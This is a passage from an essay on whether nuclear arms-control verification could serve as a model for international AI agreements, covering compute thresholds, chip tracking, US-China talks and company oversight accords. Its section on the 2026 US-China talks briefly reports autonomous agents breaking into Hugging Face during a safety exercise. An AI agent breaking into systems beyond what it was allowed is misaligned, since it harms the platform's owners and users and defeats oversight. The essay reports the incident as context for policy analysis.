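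The other property is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology will learn about many things the agreement doesn't cover, so governments resist inspections most when the technology is most integrated.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies. Long-range missiles became easy to recognise and have few uses, which made them good candidates for agreements. Warships and aircraft have many uses, but states could monitor them from a distance or limit where inspectors went. Military nuclear technology is hard to tell apart from civilian, but nuclear technology serves only a few purposes, so governments could accept intrusive inspections. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but not that they would learn about the country's defences.

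Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. They include cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. The only arms control agreement they find in this zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems.

Space technology moved into the dead zone over time. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell Soviet scientific satellites from weapons, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it. The Soviet Union wanted an agreement on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. The two sides reached no agreement in three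 rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and foresee "insurmountable challenges" to controlling its military uses. They suggest restricting what states do with AI instead of which systems they possess. A ban on certain cyber attacks, for instance, would not require anyone to inspect a model, but states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

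Their theory fits the historical cases well, but the dead zone contains only five technologies, and the researchers judged each technology's properties from the same histories they used to explain its treaties. They also treat AI as a single technology, although a hospital's diagnostic software is part of the ordinary economy and a cluster of 100,000 chips is a rare industrial site. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places such clusters between missiles and biotechnology, because they are easy to spot but may serve companies, spies and soldiers at once.

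Chemical weapons may be a closer precedent for AI. Vaynman and Volpe describe chemical technology as widely used in industry but of little importance to armed forces. Companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, but states still concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. Wide commercial use of AI might therefore not rule out inspections, but opening data centres to inspectors becomes much harder if armies also depend on them.

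### What inspections give away

A state that allows inspections may help its rival win a later war. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack.

They express the first requirement as an inequality. Leaving out the discount on future benefits, a state that admits no inspectors will keep an agreement only if:

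**[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k**

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival notices an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the value the agreement creates, *G* is the gain from becoming armed and *k* is the cost of trying. If λ is 10 per cent, *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2, the temptation to cheat is worth 8. If the rival relies on spies and satellites and τ is 20 per cent, the expected loss from exposure is only 5.6, so the state cheats. If τ were 50 per cent, the loss would be 11 and the state would comply.

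Inspections can raise τ, but they may also show the rival where to strike. If that knowledge makes attacking more attractive than complying, more inspection cannot preserve the agreement. In the model, everyone also finds out as soon as a state succeeds in arming, whereas a government could keep a powerful AI system secret for some time. Monitors would therefore have to be better at detecting the attempt than this calculation implies.

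Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three arms races. After the Gulf War, they argue, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to trust Germany without them. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could monitor without entering each other's territory.

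An inspector who checks a training run could learn similar secrets. Daley lists how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where it has bottlenecks, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues more generally that technology which improves monitoring can also improve espionage, and so make agreements harder to reach. Daley adds that a rival could store today's records and analyse them later with a more capable AI system.

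He therefore wants monitoring equipment that reports whether a site complied, reveals as little else as possible, and lets the inspected country check the reports. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks. Nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government.

Governments would also have to agree on how much uncertainty about compliance they would accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number was a seismologist's estimate of how many were needed. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

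### Baker's case for starting small

Baker's 2023 study is an early and fairly optimistic attempt to apply nuclear experience to AI. It covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian missiles, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failures, although weaker earlier systems had some.

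Baker found only one government accusation of serious secret cheating under the three missile treaties with extensive inspections. The United States accused Russia of developing and testing a banned missile 26 years after the relevant treaty took effect. An international network of sensors that monitors for banned nuclear tests detected all six of North Korea's known explosions. This is a good record, but few states are known to have tried to cheat these systems, and none of the systems had to verify software.

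Baker then asks whether the main obstacles to inspecting AI chips are worse than those governments have already overcome. He considers rules on very large training runs, with mechanisms built into the chips to record how companies use the chips.

Inspecting AI development without exposing secrets looks feasible if engineers can develop ways to protect models and data. Nearly every country has told the IAEA where its civilian nuclear facilities are, and Washington and Moscow told each other where they kept their nuclear missiles. Under their New START treaty, the inspected side put a soft cover over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing the design.

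Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting chips in large data centres would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards, or less. The estimate excludes the expense of redesigning the chips and any loss of computing speed.

The remaining obstacle is that AI inspectors would have no legal authority or precedent to build on. Baker recommends starting with a limited system designed so that governments can strengthen it later. The IAEA's powers grew this way. In the 1960s they expanded from research reactors to other declared facilities, long before the reforms that followed the discovery of Iraq's programme. Changes spread quickly when the agency could adopt them by majority vote, but took years longer when each country had to ratify them.

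This is a good argument for flexible rules, but weaker support for predicting that AI inspection will be feasible, because Baker's comparison assumes that engineers will first find a way to check chips without exposing their contents. A weak inspection system also has its own dangers, as Iraq showed.

### Six layers of verification, few of them ready

Baker and four co-authors looked more closely at the technical problems in the 2025 RAND paper. They limit themselves to computing that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Monitors would have to establish four things:

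- that companies trained and ran their declared models as they claimed
- that those models, along with their data and code, pass the agreed tests
- that companies have accounted for all the computing in known data centres
- that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips spread over many places

A cheat will choose the violation that monitors are least likely to catch. If monitors would catch a violation of the first three kinds 95 per cent of the time but find a hidden data centre only 30 per cent of the time, the system has about a 30 per cent chance of catching a cheat.

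The paper proposes six largely independent "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. Three of them rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. States could begin using these with relatively little preparation, because they have done similar things before. How well these layers would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

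The other three layers are technical, and none is ready:

- **Features inside the chip.** Some security features that could help are already common, such as secure boot, which checks that a machine starts with approved software. But inspectors would have to trust a chip that a rival may have designed or made, and states might need to replace insecure chips.
- **Network taps.** A device outside the chip would copy the data passing between chips, and analysts would compare it with the declared work. Engineers still have to build suitable taps, or find existing ones, and work out how to analyse the data.
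- **Sensors and repeated calculations.** Power meters would help estimate the total computing at a site, while a separate group of trusted computers repeated parts of the declared training to see whether the results matched. Researchers don't yet have reliable ways to detect code and data designed to fool this test.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They based this on published research and 18 expert interviews, not on a working system. The main technical obstacles may also grow as AI improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build verification that withstands a cheat's use of highly capable AI systems.

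According to Daley, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He argues that AI verification is needed sooner and recommends short rounds of testing that begin before governments negotiate, involving AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists. Baker and colleagues similarly call for funding, pilot projects and deliberate attempts to defeat the proposed equipment.

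### A threshold that keeps shrinking

The IAEA has used the same significant quantities for decades. Centrifuges made enrichment plants smaller, but they did not reduce the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. But the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as researchers improve their algorithms.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure how fast. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

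**C = k × ln F + b**

Here *k* measures the benefit of additional compute, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. The researchers estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differed in size but shared a training method. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. A year later, a developer could therefore reach the same *C* with ln *F* lower by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, which means using roughly one-sixth of the compute.

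The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Much of the spread comes from the Llama 3.1 family, whose results Ho and colleagues regard with suspicion. Without that family, the range is one to ten times a year. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the highest capability, they estimated ninefold, with a range of three to forty. Earlier research put the rate at about threefold, and they consider their higher estimate broadly consistent with that work.

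The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column uses the same chip as the earlier example and a training run of 100 days.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after three years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,070 |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 134 |
| Ninefold | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 40 |

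If an agreement covered only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could soon reach the same capability without declaring anything. A lower threshold would prevent this but would cover many more companies and universities. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 29,000 chips need about 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The 134 chips need less than 200 kilowatts and would fit in a large office building. Faster chips would reduce these numbers further.

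Hiding a run inside a declared data centre would also become easier. If the compute needed for the same capability fell threefold a year, it would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years, less than the 5 per cent error in the earlier example.

One response is to set the threshold relative to the computing power that leading developers use. Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" computing this way to avoid intruding on small users. Better algorithms also help large companies, so the most capable models may still come from the largest sites. On Ho and colleagues' scale, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year, while the best models have been gaining 0.55, so additional compute still appears to matter. But a moving threshold would stop covering older capabilities, and a model able to help someone make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous after newer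 models had overtaken it.

Daley defends training compute as a warning sign for the near future, because a very large training run uses visible resources and can produce evidence before the model is finished. In one example, monitors can reliably find sites with more than about 1,000 chips. They could then watch a given capability for three years if the computing needed to train it fell threefold each year, but for less than two years if it fell sixfold. That might give governments time to prepare defences. Daley accepts that compute is not a permanent measure, partly because developers can now make a finished model more capable by letting it do more computing when it answers.

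Another possibility is to track every advanced chip, however small the site. Chips are easier to count than plutonium dissolved in acid, so inspectors could check a random sample, as they already do with sealed cans. If 134 chips were missing from a declared stock of one million, checking about 17,000 at random would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. This would work only for registered chips, and a government could keep others off the register from the start, much as Iraq never declared its enrichment programme.

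## Would the political conditions behind the treaty hold for AI?

Even if engineers could make AI development easy to inspect, governments would still have to want inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* names political will as one of the main barriers. Each explanation for the NPT's success depends on a condition that the treaty did not create, and AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

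| Explanation | Condition in the nuclear case | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security guarantees | Protection could replace a national bomb | Access to foreign AI replaces only part of what a national system offers |
| Superpower pressure | Both superpowers could restrain others without giving up their own weapons | The two leaders are still trying to outdo each other |
| Supply | Few countries could make fissile material | Even fewer can make advanced chips, but finished models spread easily |
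| Low demand | Most governments could do without the bomb | Almost every government wants advanced AI, and so do companies |
| Enforcement | Most violators were weaker than the enforcers | The likeliest violators are the strongest powers |

### Could access replace a national system?

American protection discouraged some allies from building nuclear weapons because their own weapons would have added little to that protection. The AI equivalent would be dependable access to a powerful model that stays under American or Chinese control. An ally could use the model over the internet, or in a guarded data centre on its own territory, without holding the weights.

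This promise would be easier to believe than a nuclear guarantee in one respect, because an ally can see every day whether its AI service works but learns whether the United States will fight for it only when a war starts. The provider can also threaten to switch the service off, which is more credible than threatening to abandon an ally to invasion because it is much milder.

For the same reason, governments may not accept access to foreign AI as a substitute for their own. The provider might read what officials type, refuse military uses or cut off the service during a dispute. Iran paid into a French-led enrichment company and never received the uranium it expected, and a government that relied on foreign AI would run a similar risk.

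So far, allies have received general assurances. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, an American-led statement on AI supply chains, calls trustworthy systems "essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity". The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's foreign ministry, says AI should rest on "trusted collaboration". Neither passage promises to keep a particular model running in a crisis.

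American export policy gives some partners a reason for doubt. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips shipped to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres there, and it exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. Thai companies therefore need Washington's permission for chips that an American competitor can bring in without a licence, even though Thailand is an American treaty ally.

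Access to American AI also gives a government little reason to stop building its own systems. South Korea in the 1970s risked losing reactor finance, and perhaps the alliance, if it continued its weapons programme. A country that uses American AI today can also develop a national model, and no treaty forbids it. Guarantees might work better for purely military uses of AI, where an ally could rely on American forces to counter a rival's systems, as it already relies on them against tanks and missiles.

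### Two leaders who are still racing

Coe and Vaynman's account of superpower collusion depends on the United States and the Soviet Union sharing an interest in restraining other countries. They could pursue that interest because they already had nuclear arsenals, and neither could still hope to win their contest by building a bomb first.

The United States and China also lead the rest of the world in AI, but neither has a settled position to protect. In September 2026, President Trump said the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, agrees that the United States is ahead but says China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

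Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, think the gap is smaller. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

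The American lead makes agreement difficult whichever estimate is right. If both countries stopped now, China would have to accept second place, and letting China catch up first would mean the United States giving up an advantage that its president says he wants to keep.

### The dialogue announced in September 2026

The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the two sides set up what the White House calls the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, to "exchange views on risks and benefits". They also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and scheduled the next exchange for November (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks and the channel but used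 the term "artificial intelligence", saying only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*).

That July, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The channel might be used if agents from the United States or China broke into systems in the other country, since the victim might take it for a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to report to each other.

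The closest nuclear precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It helped the two governments avoid misunderstandings but did not limit weapons. The NPT followed five years later, but only after a partial test ban and long negotiations over West Germany.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on relations with China, widened the dialogue's purpose on 10 November. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be a first step towards the common tests that any inspection system would need.

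Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). But he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

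The most specific result came from Bessent, who said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA points out that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. The White House did publish President Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more military decisions, but neither government has defined "major" or said how it would show that a human was involved.

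In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but Xi and Trump announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. They expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

So far the two governments have discussed accidents and military decisions, but they have not agreed that any other country should go without a particular AI capability. AI therefore has no equivalent of the superpowers' pressure on South Korea or West Germany. Even a shared aim might not be enough. Trump and Xi also agreed at the September summit that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, but two weeks earlier China had voted against referring Iran to the Security Council.

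McGuire suspects that the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations now allow. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is a little more hopeful. She thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. The 1963 hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union gives her view some support, although the two countries still needed a common reason to restrain other states.

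### Chips are scarcer than centrifuges

Supply is the condition AI meets best. Kemp argues that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge, but this argument does not carry over well to advanced AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the leading chips.

American export controls take advantage of this. Bessent said in November that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, from the company's second tier. Few Chinese orders had arrived, because China was building its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". He was defending his government's policy, so his estimate deserves some caution.

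The chip controls differ from nuclear export controls in who takes part. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group because it wanted to stop the spread of the bomb as much as the United States did. China, however, is the main target of the chip controls. The United States is using the scarce supply of chips to slow China, whose help it would need to control everyone else. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and China can also restrict exports. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times.

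The American government is also unsure how much it wants to withhold. Trump suggested to Fox News that China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best (HeadTopics). This would preserve an American lead without denying China the technology for good. Urenco's governments, by contrast, normally refuse to sell enrichment technology at all. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although the Commerce Department is responsible for export controls. Bessent had publicly criticised that department for delays.

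Buyers who can't import advanced chips can rent them in other countries' data centres and use them over the internet. Chinese companies have done this, so the new rule restricts remote access as well as shipments. A government that wanted highly enriched uranium never had this option, because somebody would have had to carry the uranium across a border.

Smuggling is another weakness. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. If all 140,000 were equivalent to Nvidia's H100 and worked together for 100 days, they could complete nearly five of the 10²⁶ FLOP training runs described earlier. Mint reports a US investigation into possible smuggling by an executive tied to Megaspeed International, which the Commerce Department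 had not put on its trade blacklist.

Smuggled chips are also useful sooner than the Khan network's incomplete centrifuge plans, because a chip arrives finished and a competent AI company already knows how to use it.

The biggest leak, however, is legal, because some developers publish the weights of their models. Anyone can download these "open-weight" models and run them without permission. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The lag will have changed since then, and it depends on the tests researchers use. Even if it is a year, controls on chips keep a capability scarce only until someone publishes a model that has it. Nuclear suppliers never faced this problem, because anyone with a published bomb design still had to obtain the uranium.

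### Almost everyone wants it

Of the explanations for the treaty's success, weak demand for the bomb applies least to AI. Most governments never tried to build a bomb, which earns no money and brings sanctions on those who pursue it. A capable AI model can earn money from its first day on the market, and the *Pax Silica Declaration* describes AI as "a transformative force for our long-term prosperity".

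In the earlier example of Verdier's model, a bomb worth 10 units cost 4, so incentives worth 6 were enough to dissuade a state. If an AI system were also worth 10 in the rivalry but brought in a net profit of 5, its cost would be −5 and the incentives would have to be worth 15.

Nuclear power companies had a business reason to support the NPT, but leading AI companies would be giving up their main product if they stopped improving their models. Each would also worry that a competitor hadn't stopped. Some of their executives still worry about the technology. Three days after the Shenzhen meeting, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are (VOA).

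Governments might distinguish useful AI from superintelligence, as they once learned to want reactors but not bombs. Scher and colleagues rely on this possibility in proposing an agreement that would preserve today's AI applications and stop only further progress. They note that tens of thousands of people signed a call in late 2025 to prohibit superintelligence for now. Attitudes to nuclear tests changed within a few decades, and attitudes to superintelligence might too.

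Companies get closer to superintelligence by making their products a little better each year, whereas improving a power reactor never turns it into a bomb. Unless governments agree on the point at which a better product becomes too dangerous, they will probably keep wanting the next model.

### Who would punish a leading power?

The NPT's enforcers were stronger than most of the states they had to restrain, and inspectors never had to check whether the five recognised nuclear powers were keeping to a limit on their weapons. An AI agreement would mainly have to restrain the United States and China, because they are the countries most able to break it. Both can veto enforcement action by the Security Council.

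Other treaties suggest how a great power's violation might end. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international arrangements for lessons about AI. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining the treaty against them, and defectors revealed the program to outsiders. Russia stopped American inspections under New START in August 2022. The United States formally accused it of non-compliance five months later and cancelled Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023. Syria, a much weaker country, lost some of its rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention after using chemical weapons.

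When one great power breaks an agreement with another, the usual penalty is that the other stops complying too. This can be enough for nuclear arsenals, because a country with thousands of warheads could still retaliate if its rival secretly built a hundred more. It might not be enough for AI, because if one country trained a new system in secret for a year before anyone noticed, the other would restart a year behind. If the new system then helped its owner do AI research faster, the gap would widen, and retaliation would come too late. But if progress were slow and a lead brought little military advantage, the threat to resume training would be a reasonable deterrent.

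Each country has some means of punishing the other through trade, since the United States can withhold chips and China minerals. But the two governments already use these measures in ordinary disputes, and have promised to pause some of them only until January 2027. If Miller is right that sanctions work best against dependent governments, the American threat will probably weaken, because China is trying to depend less on American chips.

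### What American companies have promised

Governments could enforce rules on their own companies more easily. In the United States such rules are still voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*).

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and tries to stop the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

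Earlier that month, Anthropic had also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These "embedded" evaluators could learn more than an auditor who reads a report once a year. They might also see more of the daily work than an IAEA inspector, who usually visits at intervals and may go only to agreed places.

These arrangements are legally much weaker than nuclear safeguards. A comprehensive safeguards agreement binds the state, and the IAEA's Board can report a breach to the Security Council. The accord is a one-page document that its signatories adopted voluntarily, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and Trump called the approach "self-policing". A company that ignored it might embarrass itself but would break no law. According to the accord, though, its measures could later become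 law.

The right of access also differs. A state under safeguards has agreed in advance what inspectors may see, and the Board can demand more. The accord sets no single testing method, so a company and its auditor decide what the auditor examines. A company that invites evaluators in can ask them to leave, unless a contract or a law prevents it.

The accord's auditors also lack the independence of IAEA inspectors. IAEA inspectors work for an organisation of governments, and a state can refuse an individual inspector but cannot choose its own. The accord does not provide for government-appointed auditors. Its auditors report to a committee of the company they audit, so a bad finding could stay inside the company. An honest auditor could still make the company safer, but Chinese officials would have no reason to rely on the result, and no Chinese company signed the accord.

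Public rules would help outsiders judge how strict the checks are. Anyone can read the template for the IAEA's agreements. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. But in August, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the government had not published the system's rules and that smaller developers were unhappy about this. A coalition of organisations has since asked the government to publish the rules so that Congress can consult them when it writes a law (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the beginning of February 2027.

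### Three proposals and what they borrow

In the best-known proposal to apply nuclear-style inspections to AI, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. This authority would inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how companies used the systems.

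Such a body would have more power than the real IAEA, which cannot shut down a reactor or stop a country from enriching uranium. The proposal gave much less detail on why governments would grant this power or who would act on a bad report. The White House accord that Brockman signed for OpenAI three years later has no international inspectors.

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, borrows more of the nuclear system. The United States and China would lead it through a joint council, and other powerful states could join later. The two countries would each verify compliance independently, as Washington and Moscow did for their missiles, instead of relying on one agency. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside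 a monitored site.

The chip limit matches the training limits fairly well. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier examples, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. Better algorithms would make the chip limit less effective. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, then after three years the 16 chips could match a present-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight days. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms, using interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. The NPT has no comparable restriction on research, and this one would be among the hardest parts of the agreement to enforce.

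They expect most other countries to follow once the United States and China agree. Countries that refused could face sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt their projects if necessary. Without such enforcement, they think the next developer would catch up within a couple of years.

The draft avoids one complaint about the NPT, since it would let no country keep what it forbids to others. But the two leading countries would find it harder to accept, because both would have to stop. Scher and colleagues admit that it would mean giving up the American lead, forgoing benefits and risking the exposure of secrets. They also say that the political will does not exist yet, and they propose building up to it in stages.

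*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, borrows from nuclear deterrence. It argues that a state close to controlling the world through AI would threaten every other state, so its rivals would sabotage the project first, starting with cyberattacks and, if necessary, going as far as bombing data centres. If every government expects this, none should try. The paper calls this form of deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". It also recommends tighter controls on chips and model weights to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

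Their scheme needs no treaty, but it does need governments to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeds and to agree roughly on what would provoke an attack. Nuclear deterrence is less demanding, because a country only has to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see.

The bombing of nuclear sites is a discouraging precedent for attacking data centres. Israel's 1981 raid may have persuaded Iraq to start a secret programme, and after the 2025 strikes nobody outside Iran could account for its enriched uranium. A developer that expected an attack could keep copies of its models' weights elsewhere and spread its chips among hidden sites. China or the United States could also retaliate, possibly with nuclear weapons, against a country that bombed its data centres.

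### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Some nuclear specialists reject the IAEA as a model. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London think tank, argued in 2023 that nuclear governance would not work for AI, and Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies doubted that the IAEA was the best model. A central objection is that software has nothing like nuclear material for inspectors to measure. Advocates of inspections would have inspectors count chips instead, an approach with the limits described earlier.

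Another objection is that governments ran or closely regulated most nuclear programmes, while private companies build the leading AI systems. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good counterexample, because its inspectors visit private factories and it has 193 member states. But industry can also block inspections. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because inspectors might have exposed companies' secrets.

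Critics can also point out that the bomb's danger was obvious after 1945, while people still disagree about what AI might do. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, a large minority (38 per cent) of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI better than humans at every task would turn out extremely badly.

Defenders of the comparison reply that preparation doesn't have to wait for agreement about the danger. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before governments signed the NPT. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that good verification methods have helped bring about past agreements.

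This is a sound argument for research and pilot inspections, but it doesn't make a treaty likely soon. Wasil and colleagues expect countries to accept openness roughly in proportion to the risk they perceive. Trump said in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. A president who holds that view has little reason to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.
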